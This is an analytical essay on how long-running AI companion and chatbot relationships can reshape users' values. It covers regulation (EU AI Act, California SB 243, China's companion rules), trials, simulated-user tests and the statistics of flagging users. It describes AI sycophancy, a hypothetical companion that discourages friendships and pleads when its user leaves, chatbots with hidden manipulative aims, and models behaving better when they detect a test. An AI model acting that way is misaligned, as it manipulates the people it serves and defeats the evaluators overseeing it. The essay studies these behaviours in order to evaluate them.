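A source can fail this test without doing much harm. Many people have a friend who agrees with everything, and enjoy the friend's company without treating the agreement as evidence. A source is dangerous when its answers don't depend on what is true but the user has good reason to think they do. A company that advertises its chatbot as knowledgeable encourages users to think so.

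The marker also misses wrongs that don't involve false agreement, such as a companion's guilt trips.

### Illness and faith

A spiral is a process that can happen with or without psychosis, which is a medical condition, though newspapers often call these cases "AI psychosis". Lopez found that psychosis was the exception among people who posted about spirals, but Longreads mentions a woman with no history of psychosis whom doctors at the University of California, San Francisco treated for it in hospital. Hers was the first case of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal.

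The official definitions of delusion are hard to apply to a chat log. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) compares two of them. The main American manual describes delusions as fixed beliefs that resist change despite conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's classification adds that the belief must be demonstrably untrue or not shared by others, and must fall outside what the person's culture accepts. But about 10% of adults believe that AI is conscious, according to polling cited by Pollak and colleagues, so holding that belief can't by itself be a symptom. Morrin and colleagues add that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind.

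Whether a belief resists evidence is more telling than how strange it is. Lopez quotes someone who believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious. The user gave up the belief after a newer model from another company challenged it and ChatGPT admitted that it had been trying to please. Lopez points out that the admission may itself have been sycophantic, since the user was by then asking sceptical questions. Even so, the user was able to change their mind, and had until then lacked a source that would disagree.

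Chail's case is different because clinicians diagnosed him with delusions and hallucinations. A person in that condition needs medical care, and simply contradicting them often does not work.

Sincere religious belief is harder to distinguish from a spiral, because it often rests on experiences that outsiders can't check. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has studied how such experiences become vivid. People in charismatic churches at first hear God's voice as their own, and it seems to come from outside them only after months of practice. Pollak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can speed up this process, because the believer no longer has to imagine both sides of the conversation. The chatbot also makes a pastor or fellow believer less likely to step in while the person's outlook is changing fastest.

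A belief adopted quickly can still be sincere, though, and the followers of any new religion look odd to their neighbours. An evaluator can examine how the source of a belief behaves without judging the theology. If a chatbot tells two different users that each is the only prophet, at least one of the claims is false, and what it says is poor evidence for either. A scripture may be false, by contrast, but its text doesn't change to suit each reader, and a congregation will usually object when a member claims to be the messiah.

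Someone who read about the spiral, argued with its followers and found their ideas convincing would be an ordinary convert, however strange the ideas. Evaluators could easily misjudge such a person. Mehta and colleagues warn that religious statements may be especially likely to be mislabelled as delusions, and they consider their own labels unsuitable for diagnosing people or automatically restricting accounts.

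### Whether Chloe's mission is her own

Chloe's mission combines a factual belief with a value. She believes this AI is a captive mind, and she thinks a captive is worth giving up a career for. She may have cared about captives all her life, and Lopez notes that campaigning for AI rights typically fits something the user already valued. The spiral supplied the belief, which then changed what mattered most to Chloe.

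An evaluator could test the source of that belief by replaying Chloe's first evening with a simulated user who instead wonders whether the chatbot finds it restful to be switched off. If the chatbot agrees as readily as it agreed with Chloe that it minds being switched off, its agreement gave her no reason to think it was suffering. She might still be right that some AI systems have experiences, since nobody has settled that question.

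If the replay came out that way, Chloe's change would be closer to engineered conversion than to reasoned value change. She was thinking throughout, but the process bypassed her judgment by giving her agreement that looked like evidence. The more carefully she weighed it, the surer she became. She bears some responsibility for leaving her job without asking anyone else, and the company bears more if its own tests had shown how readily the chatbot endorsed such stories.

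The verdict would be different if she had also read about machine consciousness, discussed it with people who doubted her, and decided that even a small risk of keeping a mind captive justified the campaign. Her friends might still think she was wrong to leave her job, but the mission would be her own, because her reasons for it wouldn't depend on the chatbot's agreement.

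## Evaluating a long AI relationship in practice

Judging Chloe's case would take a replayed conversation, an account of whom else she talked to and some knowledge of what she valued before. A company or regulator responsible for millions of users needs tests that work at that scale. Some governments already regulate manipulative AI and companion apps, so their rules are a sensible place to start.

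### What the law looks for

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, and a system breaks it only if all four hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
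2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably weaken someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training text or from human feedback, even if nobody wanted it to, according to the guidelines. It might therefore apply to a chatbot like Chloe's. But the system falls outside the ban if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions.

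The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises the Commission's definition of lawful persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotion, while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. Ana's assistant would meet this definition if its provider had been open about its aims.

The ban protects values less than it protects decisions. The guidelines mention the forming of opinions and beliefs, but a change of outlook counts only if it leads to significantly harmful behaviour. In their example, a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and potentially suicidal. Ben is dependent but not suicidal, so a regulator would have to argue that losing his friends was a significant psychological harm.

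The Commission notes that psychological harm may build up without being obvious. It lists cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors to consider, but doesn't explain how to measure them. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 added bans on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on child abuse material, but left the existing prohibitions in force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

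California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is narrower. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* also requires them to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts.

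An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally and to undergo regular outside audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped both requirements, so a companion could talk Ben out of all his friendships and the annual figures would not show it.

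China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to describing what happened to Ben. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the banned practices, which include catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence and damaging their real relationships. Providers must remind users who seem too dependent that they are talking to an AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.

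These rules don't cover customer service, question answering or work assistants without continuing emotional interaction, so Dev's adviser would probably be exempt. They also ban content that violates "socialist core values". An evaluator who wants to judge how people's values change, rather than which values they end up with, could borrow the rules on dependence and leaving but not the ban on content.

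Chinese providers must assess their services' safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how the provider handles emergencies and complaints, and how it protects children and the elderly. It doesn't have to cover whether users' outlooks have changed, and none of the three laws requires a provider to compare what people cared about before and after months of use.

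### Trials that lasted weeks

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to measure long-term effects directly, a four-week randomised trial that OpenAI and MIT ran in 2025. Participants talked with a ChatGPT model about social and emotional topics and reported how lonely they were and how much they socialised. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, but participants chose how much to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial mainly measured well-being and dependence, not values.

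A later trial gives more evidence on how a companion's manner affects people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. The warmest of the five versions showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

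At first, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month people grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

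Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest ones put people off. Evaluators therefore shouldn't look only for extreme behaviour. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of warmth that had the most effect.

One result is directly relevant to Chloe's case. After a month, people who had used the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. Whether AI is conscious doesn't depend on how warm the researchers made this model, so its manner changed people's beliefs without giving them better evidence. The average shift was small, and most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious.

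The trial can't show whether these beliefs would have survived a break, because Kirk and colleagues measured them at the end of the four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people talked with the AI once and answered questions a month later. In that group, the warm versions had no significant effect on beliefs about consciousness. This is the closest thing to a test of a break, but it followed a single conversation, and the later answers don't show whether an effect faded or never occurred.

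Random assignment also lets researchers estimate average effects, but it doesn't show how any one person changed their mind. Four weeks of short, scheduled chats are very different from Ben's eight months. Mitchell and colleagues describe other controlled studies lasting three to twelve weeks, and note that participants drop out of long studies and may talk differently when they know researchers are keeping the logs.

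Records of ordinary use avoid that problem but create another, since a person whose values changed over a year may also have changed jobs or got divorced. The records do preserve dates, which matter. Mitchell and colleagues compare someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text may be similar, but the weekly mentions are more worrying.

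### Simulated users

Simulations can cover months of conversation in an afternoon and expose a chatbot's worst behaviour without harming anyone. *BeliefShift* (2026) contains 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a day apart. It tests whether a model notices contradictions and responds to evidence, and whether its opinions drift across sessions. Such a test could detect a model that slowly adopts its user's view without being given a reason.

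*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulated 20 students for 50 days. When the chatbot affirmed whatever students told it, their average stress ended at 0.34, compared with 0.49 in a class without AI. But their dependence on AI was 0.55 instead of 0.12, and they were less self-reliant and less happy. The pattern is plausible and illustrates how a chatbot could soothe people while making them worse off. It isn't evidence that real students would respond this way, because each simulated student was a set of numbers updated by code, and all the long runs began from the same simulated class.

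*BeliefShift* has a similar limitation. It can show how a model treats a user who changes, but not how the model would change a person. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a set of tests for effects on users, likewise warns that a good score for supporting people's agency doesn't show that they become more autonomous.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. ImpactBench used more realistic simulated users to reduce this problem, but it is uncertain how far this succeeded. The Commission's guidelines treat a system that behaves well only during evaluation as an example of deception, which the AI Act may prohibit if significant harm is likely. An evaluator should therefore compare test results with a sample of real conversations from people who have agreed to share them.

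### Separating the system from the user

An evaluator can test how the system tends to treat people, and can repeat the test hundreds of times with simulated users. Judging how a particular user came to hold their values usually requires that person's help. For four of the markers, the table shows how the question about the system differs from the question about the user.

| Marker | Test of the system | Question about the user |
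|---|---|---|
| Openness to the other side | Does it argue as well for the opposite view? | Can they state the best objection to their new view? |
| Surviving a break | Do values shift back, on average, when volunteers pause? | Do they still hold the view after time away? |
| Independent sources | Does it suggest other sources, and treat them fairly? | Whom or what else have they consulted? |
| Ease of leaving | Does it accept a goodbye, a pause and a deletion? | What would they lose by leaving, and why? |

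A system can fail tests in the middle column even when a particular user reasoned well despite it, and it can pass them all even when a user like Dev never takes up the alternatives offered.

Asking a system for two essays isn't enough to test whether it argues both sides. Suppose simulated users either approve or disapprove of eating meat, and each asks for the strongest case for one side. Judges who don't know what each user believes then score the arguments out of ten. The scores below are invented.

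| System | User approves: case for meat / against | User disapproves: case for meat / against |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 |
| Opposed to meat | 4 / 8 | 4 / 8 |
| Sycophantic | 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 |

An evaluator who tested only users who disapprove of meat would get the same scores from the sycophantic system as from the one opposed to meat. The two systems need different fixes, because the sycophantic one adopts its user's view while the other's view is fixed.

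Equal scores aren't always the right target, since the case for cruelty shouldn't be as convincing as the case against it. The judges could instead compare each argument with the best one informed people on that side have made, and record whether the system raises objections without being asked.

To test the effect of a break, researchers could ask volunteers about their values, randomly choose half of them to stop using the AI for a month, and then ask everyone again. If the values of those who paused moved back towards what they had been before they first used the AI, regular contact was probably sustaining the change. The researchers should wait before asking, because people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became most distressed in the final week, when they were about to lose the AI.

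The effects of Teng and colleagues' secret persuasion apparently lasted two weeks, so a value can last even if the person didn't reason their way to it. The evaluator should also ask the person to defend the view to someone who disagrees.

Asking users about independent sources can also mislead, because a user may have read three articles that the adviser recommended and that all support its view. It would be more informative to ask who disagrees with them and what that person's best argument is. To test the system, an evaluator can have a simulated user report that a friend or a book contradicted it, then see whether it addresses the objection or belittles the source.

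Ease of leaving is the simplest of the four to test. The evaluator can simulate goodbyes and count the steps needed to delete the account. It is also the closest to existing law, because of China's rules. What the user would lose by leaving is a separate question, since someone who can leave easily may still have no one else to talk to.

### Ben's case, test by test

The evaluator should start with Ben's companion rather than a new account, because the companion might treat a stranger quite differently from someone whose life it has remembered for months. With Ben's permission, the evaluator could copy the companion's stored memory from the fourth month and continue the conversation from there many times. In half of the runs, the simulated Ben mentions that he is seeing a friend on Saturday, and in the other half he says he is going to the gym alone.

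Suppose the companion sounds hurt or doubtful in 60 of 100 runs where the simulated Ben plans to see the friend, but in only 5 of 100 where he plans to go to the gym. It is then discouraging him from seeing friends, not just complaining that he will be away. Next, Ben asks for the best case for keeping old friends, and the companion gives two vague sentences, then reminds him that it has always been there for him. When he says he is taking a week's break, it pleads with him over several messages.

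These results would be enough to require changes to the companion. The company could make them without deciding whether Ben's new values were his own, and the changes would also help users nobody had examined. The runs would also be worth repeating with other people's histories, in case Ben had written the companion's jealous character himself.

Ben's case takes longer to judge. He can say when he began to think friendship was shallow, but he can't name anyone he has discussed it with, and in his first month of messages he described enjoying evenings with friends. A sudden break from the companion would be a cruel test because it would leave him with nobody to talk to. The evaluator could suggest that he keep the companion, with the discouraging replies removed, and see one old friend a few times.

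If he enjoys those evenings and his opinion of friendship recovers, the companion had probably been sustaining the change. If he goes with an open mind and still prefers his own company, there is much better reason to call the view his own. Either way, the tests of the companion and his early messages are good evidence that the original change was close to engineered conversion. He may keep the view, and nobody should make his access to the app depend on giving it up.

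### Why most flags would be wrong

An examination like Ben's takes days, so a company would want software to choose which users to examine. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 has been through something close to engineered conversion. The software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged user is affected is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

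If engineered conversion has affected 100 of 100,000 users, software that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 90 affected users and 4,995 unaffected ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged users will therefore be affected. These rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured how common engineered conversion is or how well software can recognise it.

Even if the software found all 100 affected users, they would still make up less than 2% of those flagged. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, nearly half of the flagged users would be affected.

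A second check of the flagged users helps much more if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If they were, and the second check were equally accurate, 81 affected and about 250 unaffected users would remain flagged, so roughly one in four flags would be right. But a second program that reads the same conversations will probably make many of the same mistakes. If it wrongly flagged half of the people the first had wrongly flagged, only about 3% of the remaining flags would be right. Asking the user is a more independent check than rereading their messages.

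The company could also examine only people at higher risk, such as very heavy users. If 1 in 50 of them were affected, about 27% of flags would be correct. But people who are lonely or simply fond of their companion would come under suspicion more often, and someone converted over a few intense weeks might never be checked.

Software that is nearly useless for judging individuals can still help to compare versions of a product. If a share $p$ of users is affected, the share it flags is

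$$f = 0.9p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85p$$

When 1 in 1,000 users is affected, the software flags 50,850 in every million. If an update doubled the number affected, it would flag 51,700. With a million users, an increase of 850 is larger than chance would usually produce, so the company would have reason to investigate the update without accusing anyone. It would first need to check that the update hadn't just changed the companion's wording in a way that set off more false alarms, because a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 5.09% would produce the same increase.

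### The cost of reading the conversations

If people reviewed every flag, they would read the private conversations of 4,995 unaffected users to find 90 affected ones. At an hour per user, that is about 56 hours of reading for each affected user found. People tell companions about their marriages, illnesses and debts, and much of what reviewers read would concern friends and relatives who had not consented.

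Having employees read users' conversations could also discourage the free reflection it is meant to protect. A woman who is reconsidering her religion may want to think aloud where her family can't hear. If she knows an employee might read her doubts because software flagged a change in her values, she may stop expressing them. Evaluators who object to AI companions monitoring users should also be slow to recommend closer monitoring by companies.

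Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly during a long study instead of relying on one form at the start. They also suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds random noise to its data before sending it. The company can then estimate totals for a large group without learning much about any individual, which suits comparisons between versions of a product. The company can't use this data to identify that Ben needs help, but at these error rates it couldn't do so reliably without the added noise either.

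Tests with simulated users should come first because they require no private messages. Evaluators could then study complete conversation histories from volunteers, and open another user's conversations only at that user's request or when someone's life appears to be in danger.

### What should follow a flag

A flag is a reason to look at the system and perhaps to offer the user something that should do no harm if the flag is wrong. One possibility is to warn people during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained the aim behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than those of people without the interface.

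This is a large effect, and more encouraging than the earlier finding that a biased writing assistant influenced people even when they had been warned about it. These warnings may have worked better because they pointed to particular phrases as people read them. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that participants noticed short labels under the chatbot's messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel at the side.

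But everyone in the main experiment was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so all the participants who saw warnings had good reason to distrust it. In ordinary use, most of the people flagged would be more like Ana. Telling her that her assistant was manipulating her could make her abandon a view she had reached through months of fair argument, in which case the warning itself would be the improper influence. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the danger of making people distrust AI indiscriminately. Their interface also revealed a hidden incentive, which Chloe's chatbot didn't have.

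A milder message would be better when the flag is uncertain. The system could mention that the user has discussed this subject with it many times, offer the strongest opposing case, and suggest someone else to talk to. Ana would lose nothing by reading this, and Dev might hear an objection for the first time. The user should be able to dismiss the message, see why it appeared, and turn such messages off.

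Closing the account or telling the user's family would be much harder to justify. China's rules require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger or the user faces a major financial loss. Extending this requirement to changes of values could mean alerting a husband because his wife has begun to question his authority. It would also repeat the mistake of the deprogrammers, who overrode people's wishes because their convictions had changed.

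Companies should also check how accurate the flags are. They could invite a random sample of flagged users, and a similar sample of unflagged ones, to paid interviews about how their views had changed. Interviewers who didn't know which users had been flagged could then judge each case. This would give the first real estimate of the software's error rates. Unflagged users would have to be included because any cases the software missed would be among them.
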